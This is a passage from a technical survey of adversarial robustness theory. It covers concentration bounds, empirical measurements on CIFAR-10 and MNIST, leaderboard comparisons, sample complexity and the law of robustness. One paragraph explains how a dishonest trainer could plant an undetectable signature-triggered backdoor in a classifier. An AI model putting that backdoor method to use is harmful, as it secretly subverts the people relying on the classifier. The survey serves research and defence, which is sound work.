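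The converse also shows that computational hardness protects a classifier only if attacks are hard on typical inputs and against the classifier actually in use. Finding the extreme values of a polynomial near a given input, the problem that Lange and colleagues had to avoid, is NP-hard in the worst case, but that doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Is there a natural example?

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task is "ad hoc". They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help with robustness at all. They also argue that natural tasks could have a similar gap between fast and unlimited attackers, because a high-dimensional input can be altered in exponentially many ways, and in cryptography search spaces that large often create such a gap.

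A large search space is weak evidence by itself that an attacker with limited computing time will fail. A string of 10,000 bits can be altered in exponentially many ways, yet the coordinate-by-coordinate attack finds errors quickly. The argument is even weaker for image classifiers, where defences that spoiled the gradients failed. Some future classifiers may be harder to attack, but there is no known natural task on which a limited attacker does much worse than an unlimited one.

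Signing photographs would not reproduce the construction either. If every camera signed its pictures, a classifier could reject any file altered afterwards. But an attacker could still put a sticker on an object before it was photographed, and the camera would sign the resulting picture. The classifier would also reject legitimate pictures that someone had cropped or compressed.

A dishonest trainer can, however, plant hard-to-find adversarial examples in an ordinary classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how to do this with digital signatures. The trainer adds a hidden check that gives any input containing a valid signature whatever label the trainer wants, and leaves the classifier's behavior on other inputs unchanged. Anyone with the signing key can trigger the check by slightly changing an input, but nobody else can find such a change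 in reasonable time or tell from the classifier's answers that the check exists. This classifier is as robust as the original in the attack game, so robustness in the game doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who holds the key.

Lange and colleagues compare such weaknesses to tiny islands in the input space, which are hard to find because they contain so little probability. Smoothing, which averages the classifier's answers over nearby points, can remove the islands without anyone finding them first. So if the islands are the only adversarial examples, hiding them may be unnecessary. But for some classifiers, smoothing strong enough to remove the islands also introduces many errors.

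### One attack against every defender

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) drop the perturbation budget and let the attacker submit any inputs that the defender cannot distinguish from natural ones. They define a transferable attack as one that succeeds against every defender with limited computing resources, without seeing the defender's classifier. They prove that every learnable classification task has such an attack, a defence, or a watermark, a way for the trainer to recognise stolen copies of a classifier. Which of these exists depends on each side's resources.

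Głuch and colleagues also have a result that parallels the converse of Garg and colleagues. If a task has a transferable attack, one can produce two distributions that are far apart but that no fast algorithm can distinguish. Such pairs are normally enough to build pseudorandom generators, but they may not be here, because producing the samples may require access to the task's own data. The result still suggests that simple tasks should be defensible, and Głuch and colleagues prove that tasks with a bounded VC dimension have defences even against attackers with unlimited computing time.

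Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) showed in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that when one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, so the watermark is unnecessary. The proof treats attackers and defenders as players in a zero-sum game. One side must have a good mixed strategy, which chooses at random among many small circuits. The quadratic advantage comes from the size of a circuit that contains all of them, which is much larger than any opponent.

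The numerical guarantees are modest. With one choice of parameters, the theorem guarantees either an attack or a defence. The attack makes every small defender wrong on at least 21% of the inputs, and the rates at which the defender flags attacks and natural inputs differ by at most two percentage points. Against the defence, every small attacker either causes errors on at most 54% of the inputs or shifts the rate of flags by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

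Cryptography can help the attacker when the defender has limited computing time. In one example, each natural input consists of a public encryption key, a visible bit and an encrypted copy of that bit, which is also the label. A classifier can learn to read the visible copy. The attacker instead sends an input whose visible and encrypted bits are independent and random, with the encrypted bit as the true label. Without breaking the encryption, the defender can neither detect the change nor do better than guess the label. In the construction by Garg and colleagues, by contrast, cryptographic signatures help the defender by letting a classifier detect changes that an attacker with limited computing time cannot conceal.

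## Do image data meet the conditions of the theorems?

The concentration theorem shows that adversarial examples are unavoidable when every set of moderate probability lies close to almost every input. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so we can't derive whether they meet this condition. But we can search an image dataset for a counterexample, such as a set that contains 5% of the images and that an attacker can reach from only a small share of the others. Researchers have found such sets in several standard datasets, so concentration explains little of the vulnerability of image classifiers.

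### Searching for an error region that is hard to reach

If a classifier's ordinary error is at least η, its robust error is at least the concentration limit, which is the smallest probability that the r-expansion of a set can have when the set itself has probability η or more. Any one such set gives an upper bound on this limit. For example, if a set with 5% of the pictures expands to only 10%, no theorem that uses just the error rate and the distribution of inputs can guarantee a robust error above 10%. A better search for such sets can lower this bound but not raise it.

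Finding the set doesn't give us a classifier that anyone could train. The classifier with this error region is right everywhere outside the set and wrong everywhere inside it, so to build it we would need to know the true label of every possible input. With that knowledge we could build a perfect classifier instead. The search therefore shows how much robust error is unavoidable at a given ordinary error, but not whether a learner can get close to that amount.

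Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans developed a general search method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Their main difficulty was having only a finite sample of pictures. If any set were allowed, the search could choose tiny balls around 5% of the sample. No other picture in the sample would be within r of them, so the set would seem not to grow. But new pictures would almost never fall inside the balls, so the set's true probability would be close to zero. The researchers therefore allowed only simple shapes and measured the result on held-out pictures. When they tried sets defined by a neural network, the results were much worse on held-out pictures than on the pictures used for the search.

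For ℓ∞ budgets, the error region is everything outside a number of boxes, T:

1. Rank the training pictures by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep a share q of them from the most crowded areas.
2. Group these pictures into T clusters and cover each cluster with a box.
3. Adjust q to make the expansion as small as possible while at least η of the pictures stay outside the boxes.
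4. Among the test pictures, count those outside the boxes and those that an attacker could move outside.

The boxes keep errors away from dense clusters, where even a small expansion would take in many pictures. As the number of boxes T grows, with a sample of at least T⁴ pictures, the smallest expansion of any region of this type converges to the concentration limit. However, this guarantee applies to the best such region, which the algorithm may not find.

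On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the search found a region containing 1.15% of the test pictures, which rose to 7.24% when the region was expanded by the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the share grew from 5.94% to 18.13%. The researchers also looked for regions that matched the error rates of well-known adversarially trained classifiers from 2018. For CIFAR-10, such a region grew from 14.22% of the pictures to 29.21%, while attacks on the trained classifier, which had an ordinary error of 12.70%, succeeded on 52.96%. For MNIST the two final figures were much closer, 8.28% for the expanded region and 10.70% for attacks on the classifier, so this classifier seemed to be near its limit already.

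### Half-spaces lower the limit

The MNIST classifier turned out to be much further from the limit than that. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) first tested the box method on a distribution for which the correct answer is known. The test used 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions and gave the attacker an ℓ∞ budget of 1. In this setting, a set with probability 50% must expand to a set with probability at least 84.13%. The box method found no region that expanded to less than 100%, while a search restricted to half-spaces found one that expanded to 84.18%.

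Prescott and colleagues chose half-spaces because of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which usually covers ℓ2 distance and equal spread in every direction. They extended it to Gaussian distributions of any shape and to other distances, including ℓ∞. For equal spread and an ℓ∞ budget, they proved that the set that grows least is a half-space defined by a single coordinate.

A half-space contains the pictures whose weighted sum of brightness values falls below a threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift this sum only in proportion to the total size of the weights, so the search looks for a sum that varies widely between pictures but whose weights have a small total size. It starts from the directions in which the pictures vary most and tries versions that concentrate the weight on fewer pixels.

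A variant of the earlier one-pixel example shows why this works. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when one particular brightness value, say in the top left corner, is among the darkest 5%, and that this value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. An attacker who can lower the value by 8/255 raises the error rate only from 5% to 6.4%. The region that Prescott and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 grew about as little, from 5.22% to 6.28%.

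| Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Best region with boxes | Best half-space |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% grows to 7.24% | 1.25% grows to 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.21% grows to 9.92% | 1.27% grows to 1.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 6.13% grows to 17.46% | 5.24% grows to 8.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.83% grows to 10.17% | 5.23% grows to 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% grows to 18.13% | 5.22% grows to 6.28% |
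| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% grows to 28.83% | 5.19% grows to 7.34% |

The concentration limit can never be below η, so the half-space figures leave little room for improvement. Finite samples aren't a serious worry either. Prescott and colleagues measured each half-space on 30,000 images held out from the search, which gives a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points for the 6.28%. A larger sample might find a better region, but that would only strengthen the conclusion.

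For ℓ2 budgets, the limit is low because the pixels of a photograph tend to be bright or dark together. If the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture were independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 0.25, an ℓ2 budget of 1 would raise any classifier's error from 5% to at least 99%. But if the average brightness of a picture has a standard deviation of 0.1, a classifier that errs only on the darkest 5% of pictures has a robust error of about 7% at the same budget. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* found similarly small growth in CIFAR-10, where a region containing 5.12% of the pictures grew to contain 6.56% at a budget of 0.98. These results are evidence against Mahloujifar and colleagues' suggestion that natural distributions are probably Lévy families, at least for small pictures.

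### Errors where people disagree about the label

Zhang and Evans (2021) object in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the concentration limit ignores labels. The limit would be the same if we assigned every picture's label by tossing a coin. It therefore takes into account even a classifier that errs only on pictures with a dark corner, which no real classifier does.

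They illustrate the problem with two Gaussian classes. In the earlier example, the classes have means of −2 and +2 and standard deviations of 1. If the true label depends only on which side of 0 an input lies, the 5% error region that grows least is at the far end of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify. An attacker with a budget of 1 can reach it from 19% of inputs. A trained classifier would more plausibly place its threshold slightly wrong, at 0.74 instead of 0. It would also err on 5% of inputs, but the attacker could reach those errors from 28% of inputs.

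To find more realistic error regions, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that a number of people gave to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. They define a picture's label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If a picture's official label is "cat", and 90% of people choose "cat" and 10% choose "dog", its uncertainty is 0.2. The uncertainty is 1 if people are evenly split between the two, and 2 if everyone chooses "dog". It averages less than 0.1 over all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over those that leading robust classifiers get wrong. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

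With an ordinary error of 8% and a budget of 8/255, this lowered the highest robust accuracy they could find from about 90% to 82%. The effect was much smaller with an ordinary error of 5%, where the figure fell from 92.4% to 91.0%. Label uncertainty mattered more at larger budgets. With 5% error and an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, for example, it lowered the figure from 91.8% to 82.9%.

Zhang and Evans's search shows that the best possible robust accuracy at that error rate is at least 82%, because it found a region that grows to 18%, and the smallest possible expansion can be no larger than that. They describe 82% as the most robustness one can hope for, which the search can't establish. A better search could raise that figure, just as half-spaces improved on boxes. Their search placed cubes around individual pictures, and because CIFAR-10H covers only the test pictures, they had 5,000 to search and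 5,000 for checking. The threshold of 0.17 also reflects the classifiers that existed in 2021, and a future classifier might make different mistakes. Even so, the constraint makes the comparison with trained networks fairer.

### The gap to the best classifiers in 2026

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still the 73.71% that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists their model first. MeanSparse, a modified version of that model, scores 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard attacks but only 73.10% against attacks adapted to the modification. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the standard scores and so ranks MeanSparse first. The 98 robust models in that survey average 53.44%.

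*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports a newer and slightly higher result, 76.63%, for a network that behaves randomly and had no adversarial training. An attacker can't rely on a single gradient from such a network, so the test averaged over 20 random runs. This makes the score hard to compare directly with those on the leaderboard, where the networks give the same answer every time.

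| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Half-space region, 5.2% ordinary error | 93.7% |
| Region with uncertain labels, 5% ordinary error | 91.0% |
| Region with uncertain labels, 8% ordinary error | 82% |
| People, on pictures altered to fool a robust network | 90.5% |
| Best randomized network | 76.6% |
| Best network on RobustBench | 73.7% |
| Average of 98 robust networks | 53.4% |

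The best network on RobustBench has a robust error of 26.3%, of which 6.3 percentage points are ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures. With the same 6.3% error on unaltered pictures, the dark-corner classifier described above would have a robust error of 8.0%, so concentration accounts for fewer than 2 of the remaining 20 points. With label uncertainty, the regions that Zhang and Evans found suggest a robust error between 9% and 18%, which still leaves at least 8 points unexplained.

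However, the comparison mixes two definitions, because the limits use the error-region definition and RobustBench uses the corrupted-instance one. The definitions differ when an attacker's changes alter what a picture shows, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks sometimes do this.

### How well people do on attacked pictures

Their network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and each person's was at least 21% lower.

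To estimate human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. This gives an average of 90.46% for the three people and 85.31% for GPT-4. If people misread 3% of those 7,371 pictures, the human average would drop to about 88%. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and changes designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further.

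The human average is close to the roughly 90% at which the researchers predict robust accuracy would stop improving, even with unlimited computing power. They see this as a sign that both figures reflect the same flaw in the test. The match is suggestive, but with three raters and an untested assumption about most of the pictures, it could be a coincidence.

The individual pictures are stronger evidence. The researchers called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a deer now looked like a horse. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Without the 727 pictures, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average rises to 96.46%. The gap is still about 17 points.

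At 8/255, people are much more robust than any network on these small pictures, but they aren't perfect, so human vision can't show that a classifier could score 100% on the test. Their mistakes also suggest that some animal images in CIFAR-10 are close enough for an attacker to turn one animal into another, although the matching calculations on samples found no overlap at this budget.

### Other distances and other pictures

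These measurements cover only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Under Hamming distance, an attacker could make the dark-corner classifier err on any picture by changing a single value, but other error regions would still be hard to reach. For example, an attacker who can rewrite 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture (60 of its 3,072 values) can change its average brightness by at most 0.02. With the standard deviation of 0.1 assumed earlier, a classifier that errs on the darkest 5% of pictures would have a robust error of only about 7%.

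Trained networks depend much more on the choice of distance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a network that has 56% robust accuracy on RobustBench when attackers can change every pixel by up to 8/255. Its accuracy fell to about 7% when attackers could instead change 20 pixels by any amount. A network trained against attacks on a few pixels kept about 32%. The gap between present classifiers and the concentration limit could therefore be much wider for some distances than it appears on the leaderboard.

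The held-out pictures come from the same collections as those used in the search, so strictly the results apply only to the processes that produced CIFAR-10 and MNIST. None of the three studies of concentration measured large photographs. There is reason to expect similar results for them, because the dark-corner example depends on how much one brightness value varies between pictures, not on the number of pixels. If some value varies by much more than the ℓ∞ budget, a classifier can in principle confine its errors to a region with few other pictures nearby.

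### Errors on inputs outside the dataset

The ordinary network on RobustBench mislabels 5.22% of unaltered pictures, and the half-space that Prescott and colleagues found contains the same share. An attacker can reach the half-space from only 6.28% of pictures, but can make the network err on every picture. The difference comes from pictures with a carefully chosen faint pattern added. These have practically no chance of appearing in a random sample, so a network can misclassify all of them without increasing its error on unaltered pictures.

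The half-space classifier, by contrast, must give the right label to all these unusual inputs unless they fall in the half-space. We can't tell from the distribution of natural pictures alone whether a learner could achieve this. The measurements therefore rule out the explanation that a 5% error rate on natural pictures makes widespread vulnerability inevitable, but there may be other obstacles to learning the right labels for altered pictures.

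They are also compatible with Ford and colleagues' findings about noise, because the noisy versions of a single picture are highly concentrated even though the collection as a whole isn't. If errors are spread evenly over the noisy versions of every picture, most noisy pictures are close to an error. If the same number of errors all fall on the noisy versions of a few dark pictures, the other pictures can be safe.

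## Does robustness need more data or larger models?

Robust classifiers for small photographs probably exist, but the best networks are much less robust, possibly because their training sets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe an adversarially trained network that, under attack, correctly classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the new pictures correctly, so most of its failure to generalise was in robustness.

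Until 2026, no one knew whether robust learning always needs substantially more data than ordinary learning. For the hardest data distributions, it needs only a constant factor more examples. For easier distributions, it can need many more, and if the learner must also predict the true label of every altered input, the number can be enormous.

### A task where robustness costs more data

Schmidt and colleagues studied two equally likely classes, one normally distributed around a point θ in n dimensions and the other around −θ. θ has length √n, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. The standard deviation σ of each coordinate is a small multiple of n^(1/4), so when n is large, a single coordinate is nearly useless for telling the classes apart.

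A learner can use one labelled example as its estimate of θ and classify new inputs by whether they point in roughly the same direction as that estimate. With n = 10,000 and σ = 5, this classifier errs on fewer than one input in 10,000. The estimate is poor, since each coordinate is off by about 5 when the true value is about 1, but these errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up all the coordinates. An attacker can stop them from cancelling by pushing every coordinate of the input against the sign of the estimate. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, this attack makes the classifier wrong about half the time.

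Averaging more examples improves the estimate. The table shows how many are enough to bring the robust error below 1% at r = 0.5, when every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1 and σ = n^(1/4)/2.

| Dimension n | Examples for ordinary error below 0.01% | Examples for robust error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 60 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | about 510 |

In high dimensions, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like √n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging about r²√n examples is enough, up to a constant factor, and that every learner fails with fewer than a constant times r²√n/ln n examples.

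The proof of the lower bound assumes that θ is drawn at random. After m examples, the learner has a best guess g for θ. Given only these examples, new inputs from the first class are normally distributed around g, and those from the second around −g. If no coordinate of g exceeds r in size, the attacker can subtract g from inputs in the first class and add it to inputs in the second. Both classes then have the same distribution around 0, so no classifier learned from these examples can do better than guessing. The same two changes work against every such classifier, so attacks provably transfer in this setting.

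The lower bound is weak at practical sizes. For a million coordinates and r = 0.5, it rules out robust learning from two examples but not from three, although averaging needs about 60.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, where every coordinate is +1 or −1 as in Nakkiran's example, a classifier that rounds its input first can learn from one example to withstand any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding step to networks substantially reduced the number of training images they needed for robustness. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

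However, more data does not necessarily close the gap between robust and ordinary training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen it.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

Learning theorists more often ask how many examples are enough for every possible distribution. In ordinary learning, the answer is roughly d/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class of candidate classifiers and ε is the allowed error. A proper learner, which must output a member of the class, can succeed with close to this many examples by choosing any candidate that fits the training data.

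Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this approach can fail completely under attack. One instance of their construction uses 300 inputs, so far apart that an attacker can't move any two of them to the same point. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that answers −1 at 100 points, one close to each chosen input, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers answer −1 at the same point.

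The VC dimension of this class is at most 1, because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. Two special points of the same classifier always get the same label, and special points of different classifiers are never both −1.

Now suppose one classifier is the target, and the data come only from the 200 inputs that have none of its special points nearby. Every label is +1, and the target is perfectly robust. A learner with 100 examples has seen at most half of the 200 inputs. If it is proper, it must output a classifier with special points near 100 inputs. It can avoid the inputs it has seen, but it can't tell which unseen inputs are among the 200. On average, at least 50 of its special points are near inputs that are among them, so its average robust error is at least 25%. An improper learner can answer +1 everywhere and make no errors.

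Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions of every size into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets. They also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d. But their bound on the number of examples it needs was roughly d·d*/ε, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class whose answers take every possible combination as the input varies. For half-spaces d* is of the same order as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is more than two million when d = 20.

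### Majority votes over robustly trained classifiers

In August 2026, Montasser (2026) removed the factor d* in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, which also gives the best possible rate when no candidate is perfectly robust. (They write that their main ideas emerged from a long process involving the language models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.)

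Suppose the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Then a constant multiple of

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples is enough for a robust error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary learning needs the same number up to a constant factor. The result holds for any perturbation set, which means that the attacker's options for each input can be any set of alternatives, not just the points within some distance.

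Both methods are forms of bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Each training run picks a candidate that fails under attack on as few of that run's examples as possible, which is an idealised form of adversarial training. Hanneke and Shaeiri's basic version trains on every subset of the training set, which takes 2ᵐ runs for m examples. The majority vote usually isn't a member of the class, so the learner is improper.

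In the class with special points, voting helps because two different classifiers never share a special point. Unless a single classifier casts half of the votes, the others outvote it, and the majority vote is +1 everywhere.

### Why at most 60d left-out examples can fail

The core of Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is a counting argument. It takes m examples that some candidate classifies robustly, leaves out each one in turn, holds the vote using all subsets of the rest, and checks whether an attacker can make the vote err on the example left out. The attacker succeeds on at most 60d of the examples, however large m is.

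For each failed example i, choose an altered version zᵢ that the vote gets wrong.

1. At least half of the subsets without example i produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Those subsets are half of all subsets, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs there. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q altered inputs.
2. No classifier is wrong at more than q of them. For the average to reach q/4, at least one subset in 16 must produce a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more.
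3. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs, if q is at least d. (Here e is about 2.718.) Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ᵐ/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
4. A classifier trained on example i is right at zᵢ, because the training run found a candidate that withstands every attack on its examples. So all the subsets behind this pattern must leave out every example on which the pattern has an error. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do.
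5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only like a power of q, and the inequality is false once q reaches 60d.

With d = 1 and q = 60, for example, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610.

A new input is as likely to fail as an example left out of the training set, so the robust error of a vote trained on m examples is, on average, at most 60d/(m + 1). With d = 10 and m = 60,000, this bound is about 1%. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on each of many initial segments of the training set and then take the majority of those votes.

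The fourth step explains why one training run isn't enough. A single robustly trained classifier may be fooled by a slightly altered version of almost every input it hasn't seen. To fool the vote, the attacker needs one altered input that fools half of the classifiers, and for most inputs there isn't one.

### How many training runs the vote needs

Training on all 2ᵐ subsets is infeasible. Montasser instead draws random samples from the training set, with replacement, and proves that a constant multiple of d* + ln(1/δ) training runs is enough. The dual VC dimension d* therefore still affects the amount of computation but no longer the number of examples.

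He also proves that a large number of training runs is sometimes unavoidable. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which any learner that makes fewer than d* training runs can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many examples it has. For d = 10, some classes need at least 2,047 runs.

The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why. Every input in this construction fools at most one of a large number of classifiers, and the training data isn't enough for the learner to identify the perfectly robust one. Suppose two training runs return the classifiers f₁ and f₂. Then f₁ outputs − and f₂ outputs + both on a positive input that fools f₁ and on a negative input that fools f₂. The construction scrambles the inputs so that nothing else reveals their labels, and the learner has to guess. With a third classifier, a majority vote would give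 the correct label, because at most one of the three can be wrong.

In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three trained classifiers achieves the best possible rate. Montasser's lower bound assumes that the learner can explore the class only through training runs, so a learner with other knowledge of the class might need fewer runs. For half-spaces, d* is small enough that the bound has little effect.

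### Why the results don't contradict each other

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost", meaning that it raises the number of examples needed for the worst-case distribution by at most a constant factor. Half-spaces through the origin in n dimensions have VC dimension n, so ordinary learning takes on the order of n examples in the worst case. The Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues has a very favourable distribution, where ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning takes about √n, both below the worst-case requirement.

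The new theorems don't contradict the impossibility results either, because they only compare the learner with the best classifier in the class. If the lowest robust error in the class is R*, the learner's robust error is at most R* plus a constant multiple of

√(R*·(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

If the attacker can make two classes indistinguishable, R* is 50% for every class of candidates, and the learner's error approaches 50%. When R* isn't zero, a simple majority vote is too crude, so Hanneke and Shaeiri use separate data to learn what share of the votes an answer should need.

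The guarantee is of little direct use for photographs. The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. With d = 1,000,000, it would take about 600 million pictures to bring the bound of 60d/(m + 1) down to 10%, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. The theorem also assumes that each training run finds the best candidate, which may be computationally intractable. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose an experiment based on the theorem, which involves training several networks adversarially on random halves of the data and taking a vote of their predictions.

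Photographs could also resemble the Gaussian task, where a fixed increase in robustness requires many more examples than ordinary accuracy does. No worst-case theorem can rule out this possibility.

### When altered inputs have their own true labels

All of these results use the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, where the classifier must match the altered input's own true label, the number of examples needed for training can become extremely large.

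Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved this in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* for any concentrated distribution and any class of rules that contains pairs differing on very few inputs. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the true rule is a half-space through the origin. Choose two such half-spaces that disagree on a share 1/(100m) of inputs. With probability about 99%, none of the m training examples falls where they disagree, so the learner can't tell which is the true rule. For at least one of the two possible true rules, the learner's ordinary error is then at least 1/(200m) about half the time. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, even an error region this small lies close to most inputs.

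The table shows the smallest training set for which this argument allows a robust error of 50% when n = 10,000 and a typical input has a length of 100.

| ℓ2 budget | Examples |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 160 |
| 6 | about 5 million |
| 8 | about 8 trillion |
| 10 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

If the budget stays at a tenth of the input's length n, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with n. For small budgets, the argument sets almost no minimum on the number of examples. An attacker who can also delete training examples can prevent robust learning by removing the few that fall where the two rules disagree, however many examples remain.

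This result is consistent with the bagging theorems because the two use different definitions of robust error. At a budget of 10, an attacker can move nearly every Gaussian input across the true boundary, so under the corrupted-instance definition even the true rule has a robust error of almost 100%. A learner can easily match the best half-space under that definition because even the best one is useless. Under the error-region definition, the learner has to match the true rule's robust error of zero.

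Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, found a similar obstacle at much smaller budgets. They considered rules like the toy spam filter's, which output "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. If two such rules have separate lists of 40 bits each and the inputs are random bit strings, each rule outputs "yes" about once in a trillion inputs. Even with 380 billion examples, there is a 50% chance that both rules output "no" on all of them. The examples then fit both rules, so the learner cannot determine which is correct. But about half of all inputs already have at least 20 ones among the 40 bits of a given list, so 20 flips are enough to reach a string on which the two rules disagree.

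In this case, the required number of examples grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of examples is enough if and only if the number of flips grows no faster than ln n. This threshold is far below the √n flips at which concentration of measure takes effect on random bit strings.

Without assumptions about the distribution, robust learning can be impossible even when the attacker can flip only one bit. Suppose the first two bits of every natural input are equal, and the true rule returns either the first bit or the second. Both rules are correct on every natural input, so no amount of natural data can distinguish them. After the attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, so any classifier's answer is wrong under one of them.

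This is a simple case of the difficulty with image classifiers, where natural pictures don't determine the labels of altered ones. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that a learner can avoid the problem for list rules if it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. It starts with a string of all ones, sets each bit to 0 in turn, and checks whether the label changes. For photographs, most of these labels are already known, because a small change rarely alters what a picture shows. Adversarial training relies on this when it gives altered pictures their original labels. The exponential lower bounds are therefore unlikely to explain why image classifiers are vulnerable.

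### Smooth fits need many parameters

The networks may also be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a "law of robustness" in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Roughly, a model can fit noisy data with about as many parameters as training examples, but to fit the data smoothly it needs about d times as many, where d is the dimension of the input.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the model's output can change as the input moves. Inputs are scaled to a length of about 1. If a model with p parameters fits m examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the noise,

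L ≥ √(mn/p).

With m = 50,000 and n = 3,072, a model with 50,000 parameters would have an L of at least about 55. Somewhere, its output would change at a rate of 1 per 1/55 of an input's length. Reducing L to about 1 takes around 154 million parameters.

The proof applies concentration of measure to the model's output:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L, and give the examples random labels of +1 and −1. In a concentrated distribution, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. It can't be close to +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and close to −1 on another.
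2. One of those two sets must have a probability below about exp(−n/L²). The chance that the function fits all m labels is therefore at most about exp(−mn/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, ignoring logarithms. Unless p is at least about mn/L², it is very unlikely that any of them fits.

The law is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a model can fit the training examples by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each one. Storing the positions and heights takes m(n + 1) numbers.

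The law can weaken or fail when one of its assumptions doesn't hold. If the labels have no noise, a small smooth model might fit the data perfectly. If they are noisy, a learner can stop training before its error falls below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early improved robustness. The law also assumes that the inputs come from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this condition, and the bound weakens to √(m/p), which a smooth model can satisfy with about as many parameters as examples. The law still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one.

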